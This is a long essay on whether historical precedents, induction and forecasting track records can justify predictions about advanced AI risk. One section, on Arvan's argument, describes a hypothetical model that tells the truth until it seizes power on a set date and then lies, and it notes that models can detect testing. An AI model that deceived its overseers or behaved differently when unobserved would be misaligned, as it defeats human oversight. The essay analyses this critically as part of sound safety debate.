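A closely related charge is that people who call AI unprecedented have made their position impossible to refute. An unnamed writer makes this charge in the Substack post *But AI is Different*, using three arguments that the risks of AI are exaggerated. The first is that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so they can control AI. The second is that humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue a goal, so nobody should expect AI to. The third is that AI companies still employ programmers instead of spending the money on computing power, so current AI is not improving itself in the way people fear. The writer says opponents answer each argument by saying that a superintelligence would be different.

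The writer describes three moves that protect this answer from evidence. In "reference-class escape", the opponent says that superintelligence lies outside any sample of past cases. In "capability-as-universal-solvent", they say that enough intelligence would overcome any bottleneck. In "disanalogy on demand", they claim whatever difference from a precedent they need, which they can do because nobody has specified the future system. The writer thinks this explains why people who know the same facts can put the risk of disaster at 1% or 50%.

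This is a good criticism of people who won't say what the difference is or why it matters, but it is less fair to those who do. Someone who claims that AI could take over whole office jobs without any reorganisation has named a difference that researchers can look for. Defenders of precedents can also protect their view from evidence. Someone who believes that new technologies always spread slowly can dismiss any example of fast adoption as superficial use.

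The writer's other argument is that if people can't explain past events, they should do even worse at predicting an unprecedented system by armchair reasoning. Historians and economists have full archives but still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output.

However, people can predict things they can't explain. Sailors used tables to predict the tides centuries before Newton explained them. Their tables worked because the tides had repeated many times. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI, so the argument does give some reason to doubt forecasts about it. But it gives at least as much reason to doubt the historical precedents. To infer from the history of slavery that people can control AI, we need to know why coerced populations stayed under control and why slavery ended, and the writer has just said that nobody can agree on why it ended.

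A commenter who signs as Luci and claims to be an autonomous AI agent similarly objected that putting an unprecedented system into a reference class is as hard to justify as taking it out of one. If the difficulty of explaining the past is a reason to doubt that AI will be different, it is also a reason to doubt that AI will be like coerced populations or earlier technologies. Another commenter accepted historical data as a guide to how quickly AI will spread, but not to whether it will automate all mental work. Electricity and television never had a clear way of doing that, so their failure to do it is weak evidence about AI.

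### Predicting that AI will be ordinary

Luci is right that the argument works in both directions. "AI will turn out to be a normal technology" is a forecast about a system that nobody has observed, just as "AI will kill everyone" is. Scott Alexander made the same point about uncertainty in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that AI will be fine because nobody has any idea how it will go.

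People who expect AI to be ordinary may answer that they have the better starting point, since most new technologies have not destroyed or transformed the world. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a reference class, so only people who accept some precedents can use it. They then have to explain why that class is a good one for AI.

Luci then argued that great uncertainty is a reason for caution when one possible outcome is a catastrophe. This doesn't follow from uncertainty alone either. We would also need some reason to think that the catastrophe is likely enough to matter, and that the proposed precautions would make it less likely. Someone who rejects all precedents has neither, because every reason to think that testing or monitoring reduces danger comes from past cases.

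"AI will be unlike anything before" is a prediction too. Anyone who uses it to support a forecast about what AI will do has to specify a difference, explain how that difference will change the outcome, and give evidence for this. Ćirković and Walker, for example, point out that there were no economies for more than 99.99% of the universe's history, and they infer from this and similar cases that something equally new will probably appear again. Someone who rejects every inference from the past can't make that argument, and can't rule out that advanced AI will turn out to be exactly like electricity.

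## If precedents about AI are worthless, what else becomes worthless?

A person's reasons for rejecting precedents may prove too much even if they don't undermine themselves. If someone dismisses a comparison because nobody has observed advanced AI, critics can look for other beliefs the person holds about unobserved things and argue that the objection applies equally to those beliefs. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument.

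### The argument in ethics

The name comes from J.L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie argued that nothing is objectively right or wrong, partly because objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. He thought his opponents' best reply was to find other things people accept that are just as strange.

Recent versions use reasons for belief. Suppose the objection to morality is that it gives people reasons to act whatever they happen to want. Evidence seems to do something similar, since a person who has seen the fossils has a reason to believe in dinosaurs whether or not they want to. Hallvard Lillehammer's *Companions in Guilt* (2007) and a 2019 collection edited by Christopher Cowie and Richard Rowland examine many such arguments. A typical one runs:

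1. If the objection defeats moral beliefs, it also defeats beliefs about what people have reason to believe (the parity premise).
2. It does not defeat beliefs about what people have reason to believe.
3. So it does not defeat moral beliefs.

The argument is valid, so an objector has to deny a premise. Cowie denies parity. On his view, evidence can make a hypothesis probable without giving anyone the kind of reason Mackie found strange. Jonas Olson rejects the companion, holding that there are no such reasons for belief either. Mackie was prepared to use both replies. He thought he could explain most of the proposed companions, such as number and causation, without appealing to anything strange, and he was willing to reject any he couldn't.

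### Forecasts that governments have to justify

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the most careful objections to forecasts about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

They describe three ways for a forecaster to persuade a skeptic. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with drivers. The second is to calculate from a trusted model. Astronomers combine these two to estimate the risk from asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. The third is to offer a personal judgement and point to a good track record of forecasts.

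Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail here. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some models use a human brain's computing to estimate how much such an AI would need, but this is guesswork and doesn't address loss of control.

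That leaves judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among people with a strong record of forecasting other events, the median was 0.38%.

It is also hard to tell from forecasters' records whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which is better, and conclude that nobody could ever detect such an error. That conclusion is too strong, because their calculation assumes that the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions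 would be enough. The better forecaster's expected lead on the usual logarithmic score would then be 2.5 points, against a typical random fluctuation of 1.6. But nobody has a record of a thousand settled questions about rare disasters, so in practice the error still can't be detected.

Their claim is also narrower than their critics sometimes notice. They don't object to academics or companies making these forecasts or, in principle, to giving a unique event a probability. They say the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". But they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by forbidding companies to release models openly, owes the public a justification that reasonable people could accept. So they don't reject induction, and the general collapse argument doesn't apply to them.

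A companions-in-guilt argument might still apply, because the essay itself makes a claim that is open to the same objection. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That compares the chance of extinction in two futures that no one has observed. A reader pointed out in the comments that uncertainty should count against this claim too.

Parity seems to hold here. People can know that one option is safer without knowing how dangerous either is. Drivers know that seat belts reduce the risk of death even if they can't estimate their chance of crashing. But researchers have plenty of crash data, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had only promised to give their reasons in a later essay. They could drop the claim and argue instead that people who want restrictions have the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle, but it gives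 no reason to think that unrestricted development is safer.

### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, paired AI with nuclear war. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. She cites James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, who compared forecasting their next use to forecasting an American election from the results before 1804. Governments still have to judge, for example, whether a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would make a nuclear attack more likely.

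Hickman also argued that refusing to give numbers leaves people with words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. With numbers, readers can see how opinion changes and who turns out to be right. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They had raised it to 70% by 11 February 2022, when commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

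Ukraine is a weak comparison, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that people can be skilled at forecasting geopolitical events. Nuclear war is a better one, but they could give up numerical estimates there too. Governments can install hotlines and guard warheads without publishing a percentage. They must still decide how much to spend on this danger and how much on others, which requires at least a rough judgement of how likely each is. Hickman is right that governments make this judgement even if nobody writes it down, but she doesn't show that writing it down gives it a better basis.

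One of her own examples illustrates this. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a hugely disruptive cyberattack that uses AI, and would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand if that attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the stated total. Readers can catch the mistake only because she used numbers, which supports her case for using them, but the mistake is also a sign of how loosely people choose such numbers.

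### Do Narayanan and Kapoor meet their own standard?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI will probably change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and institutions adapt slowly. This inference from history looks like the kind they had told governments not to trust.

They can point out that slow adoption has a reference class, because many technologies have spread through economies while people kept records, whereas human extinction has none. Their earlier essay also allowed for "qualitative insights" from past breakthroughs and recommended forecasting AI's economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on such questions. A government can also prepare for gradual change without restricting anyone.

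The difference is smaller than it may seem. "Decades" is a rough number, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer it as a guide to policy. They have also written that the choice of a reference class comes down to the analyst's intuition, and other analysts have different intuitions. The AI Futures Project, for example, thinks that AI will begin to improve itself repeatedly within 2 to 10 years. It expects the resulting systems to be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

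The wider history of adoption, like the slow spread of electric motors, is no evidence against self-improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed the industrial revolution as a guide to whether people will lose control of AI, but it is no better as evidence that people will keep control. Their 2025 paper also gives separate reasons for optimism about control, such as monitoring and fail-safes in other industries, which anyone can assess without deciding how similar AI is to electricity. So parity does not hold for forecasts of adoption, but it does hold if someone uses the same history to show that AI will be safe.

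### Keeping only the alarming precedents

People who worry about AI can make the opposite mistake. They often reject the most reassuring precedent, that humanity has never died out. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that because the base rate of human extinction is zero, any estimate of the risk from technology should start from zero.

There are good answers to this. No species could observe its own extinction, so every surviving species has a perfect record of survival. A perfect record also doesn't imply zero risk. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries, and Laplace's rule would put the chance of extinction in the next one at 1/3,002, or about 0.03%. People who worry about AI can add that none of those centuries contained machines more intelligent than people, so the record may be irrelevant.

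People who reject precedents because none involved superhuman machines are inconsistent if they then argue that more intelligent species have always replaced less intelligent ones, because those cases didn't involve such machines either. Scott Alexander compared both kinds of precedent on Astral Codex Ten. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. About a dozen human ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species, and he says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk of about 100%. Alexander isn't being inconsistent, because he used the comparison to show that neither rate settles the question.

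Someone who kept only the second record would need to explain why it is more relevant. They might say that species, unlike inventions, compete with one another, and that AI systems with aims of their own would compete with people. That would be a relevant difference if it were true. But the record is weaker than it seems, because a species can disappear by evolving into its successor. Fossils from Kenya also suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for nearly half a million years.

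Failed warnings raise a similar problem. Alexander has argued that earlier false alarms about AI don't discredit later warnings, and his readers debated this on Astral Codex Ten. One defended him by distinguishing warnings that AI will become dangerous at a particular level of computing power from warnings that it will become dangerous some day. If AI reaches that level safely, this refutes only the first kind.

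A year without a serious AI accident should reduce people's confidence that AI is dangerous if they would have treated an accident as evidence for that view. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is on a dangerous path, and that the chance of a serious accident this year is 50% if it is and 20% if it isn't. An accident should raise their 30% to about 52%, and a year without one should lower it to about 21%.

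### Does radical uncertainty favour going ahead?

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued from history that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. People had no idea what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and he thought AI forecasters were no better placed. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also thought society should go ahead with AI.

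Alexander replied with a story about astronomers who spot an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. People wouldn't know what to expect, but they wouldn't conclude that it was safe. He also objected to treating extinction as just one possibility among many. If people listed a hundred things the aliens might want, from uranium to religious converts, and gave each a 1% chance, they could halve their estimate of the danger by thinking of another hundred.

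Alexander is right about this. Extinction might also come about in many ways. If there were thirty mutually exclusive routes to it, each with a 1% chance, the total risk would be 30%.

But Alexander then says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. His objection applies to this rule too, because dividing the possibilities into a statement and its denial is as arbitrary as dividing them into a hundred scenarios. The rule also gives 50% to "bloxors are greeblic and heavy". Giving both statements 50% implies that bloxors are certain to be heavy if they are greeblic, which nobody has any reason to believe. The problem doesn't affect Alexander's estimate of a 33% risk from AI, which he says he reached by thinking about the question at length.

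Cowen called Alexander's account of his post "a gross misrepresentation" in a reply that *AI 6 Agents of Change* quotes. He had also argued that a long period of stability is ending anyway, so people can't keep the world as it is and can choose only whether to get something in return for the upheaval. His complaint is fair, because this argument compares two uncertain futures and doesn't infer, from the fact that nobody knows what AI will do, that it is safe.

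Cowen's agnosticism conflicts with predictions he makes in the same post. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, thinks it may prolong American dominance, and rules out international cooperation. If nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, he can't predict that they will be good on balance.

He could reply that some of these are short-term forecasts, which he thinks people can make. That might be true of the prospects for a treaty, but not of the balance of good and bad. He could point out that fire and the printing press turned out well, but then he would be using them as precedents for AI, which would mean people can foresee something about it after all. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* concluded, more consistently, that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

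The claim that change is coming anyway doesn't settle much either, because people could still influence how fast it comes. *AI 6 Agents of Change* reports that Alexander compared AI to climate change. If China won't stop burning coal, warming is harder to prevent but still harmful.

Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen has since tried another test, challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. But nobody could collect on a correct bet that AI, or an asteroid, will kill everyone, so a lack of such bets is little evidence about AI in particular. Yglesias adds that people worried about AI have given him mostly optimistic advice about AI investments, and that some of it, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, paid off. Their success is some evidence that they understand how fast AI is growing, but much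 weaker evidence that they are right about the danger.

### Can tests ever show that a language model is safe?

Marcus Arvan argues that researchers can never reliably establish that a language model is aligned, meaning that human values guide its behaviour. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in January 2025, he compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything researchers observe before that date fits both rules. The date has now passed, but the example works with a later one.

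Arvan says that there are infinitely many such rules because a model can face an unlimited number of situations, and that researchers can test only a few of those situations. He thinks studying the model's inner workings has the same limitation, and he calls the argument a proof.

The second rule has the same structure as "grue", so critics can construct a similar rule about anything they trust. Engineers test a bridge with a limited number of loads, and the results also fit the hypothesis that it will stand until next New Year's Day and then collapse. A surgeon's thirty years of honest work also fit the hypothesis that she will be honest only until next Tuesday. If such a hypothesis were enough to rule out trust, nobody should cross the bridge or have the operation.

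Arvan can't comfortably accept that consequence, because his own solution relies on precedents. He concludes that people can make AI behave adequately only in the ways they make one another behave, through police, armed forces and social incentives. But all the evidence that police deter crime comes from the past, and it also fits the hypothesis that police will deter crime only until an AI gains power. So if his proof shows that we can't rely on tests to tell us how an AI will behave, it also shows that we can't rely on police to keep it in check.

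The infinite number of rival rules doesn't matter by itself either. Someone could give a 99% probability to the rule of always telling the truth and divide the remaining 1% among the rivals. The rule that switches to lying on the first day would get half of that 1%, the rule that switches on the second day would get a quarter of it, and so on. To show that this person is too trusting, Arvan would need evidence about language models.

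There are good reasons to trust tests of AI less than tests of bridges or a surgeon's record, and Arvan mentions some of them. Models, unlike bridges, can often detect that they are being tested. No test has put a model in control of humanity, so nobody has seen how one would behave in that position. People have long experience of other people, and few individuals have the power to do as much damage as such a model could. But only these specific differences justify trusting tests of AI less, and Arvan's general argument doesn't need them.

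Researchers can also test for some of these differences. A model whose parameters stay fixed can change its behaviour on a particular date only if something in its input reveals the date, so testers can give it false dates and see what it does. Convincing a capable model that it had taken control of the world would be far harder, so Arvan's worry remains serious for situations that no test can imitate.

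### What the argument leaves open

The comparison with bridges shows that a limited number of tests isn't enough reason to distrust a model. It doesn't show that any model is safe, or that any particular test is good. Similarly, a moral belief can survive Mackie's objection and still be false.

A critic can therefore use a companions-in-guilt argument to show that someone who rejects precedents has inconsistent beliefs, but not to show which of those beliefs they should change. Narayanan and Kapoor could become consistent by withdrawing their claim that restrictions would increase the risk, and Cowen could do so by no longer expecting the good to outweigh the bad. Neither change would make estimates of extinction more reliable, or make electricity and extinct species better guides to AI.

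The argument also depends on finding a belief that the other person won't give up. This is easy with Arvan, who relies on the police, and with nearly everyone else, since they trust bridges enough to cross them. But a thorough skeptic could consistently hold that tests of bridges and tests of AI are equally worthless as evidence.

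## Is it rational to forecast a new technology without any assurance that induction works?

A skeptic who thinks tests of bridges are worthless as evidence still has to decide whether to drive across one. *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from Reichenbach's book *Experience and Prediction* (1938), makes a similar point about steering. A driver who wants to go right turns the wheel right, but a philosopher who really expected nothing from past experience might as well turn it left. Reichenbach agreed with Hume that nobody can prove an inductive conclusion true, but he thought it could still be rational to bet on one, even for someone who accepts the collapse argument.

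### The best available bet

Reichenbach compares induction to surgery. A doctor tells a gravely ill patient that an operation may not work, but that nothing else could. The patient has a good reason to have the operation, even without assurance that it will succeed. But the doctor knows from experience that nothing else could work, so Reichenbach needs an argument for induction that doesn't rely on experience in the same way.

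He first defined the aim of induction as finding series of events whose frequencies have a limit. A frequency has a limit if, as the series continues, it eventually stays within any chosen distance of a single number, however small that distance is. As we keep tossing a fair coin, for example, we expect the share of heads to approach one half. His method, which philosophers call the straight rule, is to bet that the limit equals the frequency observed so far, so if *m* out of *n* cases had some feature, the bet is *m*/*n*.

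Suppose that the limit exists. By definition, the observed frequency will at some point come within one percentage point of it and stay there. Someone who always bets on the observed frequency will then be right to within a point from that time on. The argument assumes nothing else about nature, and it gives this table:

| | The frequency has a limit | The frequency has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the straight rule | Finds the limit eventually | Fails |
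| Follow some other method | May or may not find it | Fails |

A clairvoyant who correctly named each event in advance might seem to succeed even in the right-hand column. Reichenbach answers that people would have to check her record to know that she could predict events. If she is right nearly every time, the frequency of her successes has a limit, which people can find by applying the straight rule to her record. The world would then be predictable in at least that respect.

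On this view, a forecast is a wager, and the forecaster needn't believe it will come true. Someone who rejects every inference from the past to advanced AI could therefore still forecast rationally, but only by betting on the same regularities as other forecasters while denying that these regularities give any reason for belief.

### Too many rules and too few cases

Reichenbach's guarantee also covers many other rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of rules that add a correction to the observed frequency, which shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. A cruder rule is to bet on 90% for the first million cases, whatever happens, and then follow the straight rule. This rule also finds every limit that the straight rule finds. So for any number someone wants to bet on today, there is a rule with the same guarantee that gives that number.

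Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is simpler and carries the smallest risk, and that the choice matters little because all these rules agree in the end. In *On vindicating induction* (1963), Wesley Salmon offered a stronger argument, that the rival rules lead to contradictions. He required that the chances a rule gives to all the possible outcomes add up to 1, and that an outcome's chance not change when someone merely redescribes the outcomes. Adding the same correction to every outcome breaks the first requirement, and Laplace's rule breaks the second. After four failures and no successes, Laplace's rule gives success a chance of 1/6 if the only outcomes are success and failure. If we divide failures into cheap and expensive ones, the general version of the rule gives success a chance of 1/7, though we have learned nothing new about success.

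The straight rule gives zero under both descriptions, so it passes. But zero is a strange estimate for someone wondering whether a fifth attempt will succeed. Salmon also had to restrict which predicates people may use, because otherwise "grue" causes contradictions for the straight rule too. His case against the rival rules therefore depends on solving Goodman's riddle.

The guarantee also does not specify when the bets will become accurate. Any finite record is compatible with any limit, so even if a thousand AI systems behaved well, the share of well-behaved systems could still settle near zero. People have only short records when they make decisions. Salmon acknowledged in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers.

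An insurer can mostly ignore these problems because, with thousands of cases, the choice of rule hardly matters. After seven successes in seven trials, Carnap's cautious forecaster gave 52% and his bold one gave 89%, but after 7,000 in 7,000 they would give 98.6% and 99.99%. With no cases, the straight rule gives no answer, since 0/0 is undefined, and with one case it gives 0% or 100%. A forecast about the first superhuman AI must therefore come almost entirely from the choice of rule.

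A single event also has no frequency, and the first superhuman AI will arrive once or not at all. Reichenbach later advised using the frequency in the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For a 40-year-old driver, that class might have thousands of members. The class of superhuman AI systems has none, and wider classes, such as inventions or intelligent species, bring back reference class tennis.

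Reichenbach also compared induction to casting a net in an unexplored sea, where it is better to try than to be certain of catching nothing. The philosopher Marc Lange objected that this assumes trying has no downside. A government that restricts AI because of a bad forecast may lose useful medicines. But refusing to forecast also has downsides, because the government must still decide whether to restrict AI. The best bet depends on these downsides, which the table leaves out.

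### Betting on methods instead of events

Reichenbach's answer about the clairvoyant suggests another approach. If people can learn from her record that she is reliable, they can also follow her advice. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, sees this as one of two workable ways to rescue Reichenbach's argument. Gerhard Schurz developed it in detail as meta-induction, which applies induction to the track records of prediction methods.

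The simplest version is to use whichever method has done best so far, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls "follow the leader". This can fail badly if, for example, there are two methods and the one the follower chooses is always wrong while the other is right. The follower starts with the first method, which errs, and switches to the second, which then errs too. After 20 forecasts, each method has made 10 errors but the follower has made 20. Mathematicians take such cases seriously. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014), for example, assumes an adversary who chooses how well each expert does in order to make the player regret their choices as much as possible.

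Averaging the methods avoids this trap. Each method begins with equal weight and loses some whenever it does badly, so the forecast moves gradually towards the methods with better records. In the standard version, a method with a total loss of *L* has a weight proportional to e^(−*ηL*), where *η* sets how quickly the forecaster reacts. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, and averaging two forecasts never costs more than the average of their losses, then after *n* forecasts with *k* methods the weighted average's total loss exceeds that of the best method by at most

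(ln *k*)/*η* + *ηn*/8.

The first part is the cost of not knowing at the start which method is best, and it shrinks if the forecaster reacts faster. The second is the cost of reacting to mere luck, and it grows. The best compromise is *η* = √(8 ln *k* / *n*), which makes the two parts equal. Dividing the total by *n* gives the most that the average can lose per forecast compared with the best method:

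√(ln *k* / (2*n*)).

With 4 methods, this bound is about 0.19 after 20 forecasts and 0.019 after 2,000. Even with 1,000 methods, it is only 0.042 after 2,000 forecasts. The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of events, including sequences chosen by an adversary, so the proof doesn't assume that nature is uniform. Unlike Reichenbach's, this guarantee also gives a definite bound for the short run.

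The strength of the guarantee depends on how forecasts are scored. Suppose that the loss is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so that saying 50% always gives a loss of 0.5. If the best of the four methods has an average loss of 0.3, the guarantee after 20 forecasts is an average loss of at most 0.49, barely better than saying 50% every time. The guarantee is stronger under the logarithmic score. Sterkenburg gives a bound for an average that starts with equal weights on four methods: its total loss never exceeds that of the best method by more than 2 points. Over 20 forecasts, that is 0.1 points per forecast, on a scale where saying 50% gives a loss of 1.

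Schurz then uses this result to defend ordinary induction. Scientists who extrapolate from observations have so far predicted much better than people who use crystal balls. A forecaster who weights methods by their records should therefore give most weight to scientific induction. This step relies on facts about past success, but Schurz argues that it isn't circular, because a mathematical proof justifies weighting methods by their records.

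### Wolpert's and Sterkenburg's objections

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems seem to show that choosing a forecasting method by its track record can't work. Every method has the same expected loss on the gap score when averaged over all possible sequences. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert argues that choosing the method that did worst on new cases works as well as choosing the one that did best, unless we assume something about how the methods suit the problems they will be used on.

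Schurz can accept the theorem and keep his guarantee. After 2,000 forecasts, weighted averaging can do worse than any of its four methods by at most 0.019 per forecast. If its average loss over all sequences equals that of one of these methods, it can beat that method by 0.5 per forecast in at most 4% of sequences, because its small losses in the other sequences must offset those wins. Schurz considers this favorable, since the forecaster risks little and may gain a lot. He adds that the theorem's average over all sequences relies on the coin-tosser's assumption, under which no method can learn anything.

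Wolpert answered that his theorems don't depend on assuming that all possible worlds are equally likely. Loosely speaking, across all the ways of assigning probabilities to possible worlds, one method beats another as often as it loses. So Schurz's guarantee gives no reason to expect that weighted averaging will do better than a rival. Wolpert is right about this, but Schurz doesn't need such a reason. He guarantees that weighted averaging won't fall far behind the best available method, which is a reason to use it even for someone who has no idea which world they live in. Ebtekar and colleagues take a similar view of their own bounds, saying that people can't be sure the world has any structure but can understand what their own methods are able to predict.

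Sterkenburg was more sympathetic, concluding in 2020 that Schurz's argument comes remarkably close to justifying induction, but he noted that it justifies sticking with induction only for now. If astrologers began to predict better than scientists, the same argument would eventually justify relying on astrology. Schurz can accept this, because a defence of induction that no evidence could overturn would be suspicious.

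Sterkenburg's other main worry was that the guarantee compares the forecaster only with methods already in the pool, while people keep inventing new ones. Schurz replied with versions of the result in which the pool grows, although a method added later still has no record from before it joined. These versions are possible roughly because the bound in the formula still shrinks to zero if the logarithm of the number of methods grows more slowly than the number of forecasts. The pool can therefore double each time the number of forecasts doubles, but doubling every hundred forecasts would be too fast.

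The pool also matters because a weighted average can never be higher than the highest forecast in it. If every method in the pool underestimates progress in AI, the average will too. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that many learning algorithms need a model as an input and are justified relative to that model. Meta-induction is likewise justified relative to its pool, and AI forecasters have to decide which methods to include.

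### How forecasts about AI have turned out

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) to predict the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, years ahead of that forecast.

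The institute warned that the problems change and that models may score lower on later sets, though the forecast for 2026 will still resolve at 33% or more. A reader added that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 14% is about two. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in general would get five or more right about 5% of the time. The forecast was therefore probably too low, but the size of the error depends on a difference of three problems. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which may come from a different set of problems than the 33%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of such evidence, warns that a record can contain many scores without measuring one stable quantity.

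Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a different group, 421 people who answered a survey about the coming year. Many were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The table compares some of their median forecasts with the outcomes, along with later results that Todd collected.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Reported by |
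|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | Epoch AI |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the main national problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% | Epoch AI |
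| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 | Todd |

In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, who sits on the institute's panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026. He attributes such errors partly to doubts about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which led him to forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one, though mathematicians have not yet fully checked the result.

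Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He chose the examples himself, and some of the 2026 questions are still open. Not all of the examples suggest faster change. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet, and Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high.

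In the 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction from AI and answered questions on other subjects. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI but overestimated green technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So these forecasters weren't too cautious about technology in general.

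### What so short a record can support

Four of the benchmarks in the table can show how meta-induction would work with two methods. One uses the survey's median forecast, and the other assumes that each score will stay where it was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median forecasts missed by an average of 0.10 and the no-change forecasts by 0.40. Using the formula for two methods and four forecasts, weighted averaging would now give the median forecast 80% of the weight. Some respondents answered the survey after OpenAI had announced much better scores for its o3 model. If the no-change method starts from those newer scores, the median forecast's weight falls to 72%.

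In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, individual forecasters failed to beat either a no-change rule or one that extended current trends. There was only weak evidence that even the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat trend extrapolation. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A meta-inductivist who used all these questions would therefore trust the no-change rule much more than one who used only AI benchmarks. The regret bound applies to whichever series they choose, but it doesn't determine which series the next question about AI belongs to, which is the reference class problem again.

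The misses also amount to fewer independent errors than they seem to, because AI abilities tend to rise together. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI achieved on three benchmarks, and 2.3% to its gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts' figures were 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6%. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. If all four depended on a single surprise, the ratio could be as low as about 4 to 1, the ratio for the Olympiad alone.

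Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that forecasting researchers disagree about how to interpret the errors in AI forecasts. Some treat them as one large correlated failure and expect later forecasts to do better. Others suspect that AI is unusual, and that starting from historical base rates, which works well elsewhere, works less well here than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws. These laws describe how models improve regularly with more computing power and data. Several more years of resolved questions might distinguish these explanations, but only if the errors stop being correlated.

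But forecasters can learn from even a short record. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress on a mathematics benchmark in a forecasting experiment that began in 2021. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The record so far is a good reason to raise near-term benchmark forecasts that rely on old base rates, but a much weaker reason to expect any particular rate of progress in the 2030s.

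### From benchmarks to advanced AI

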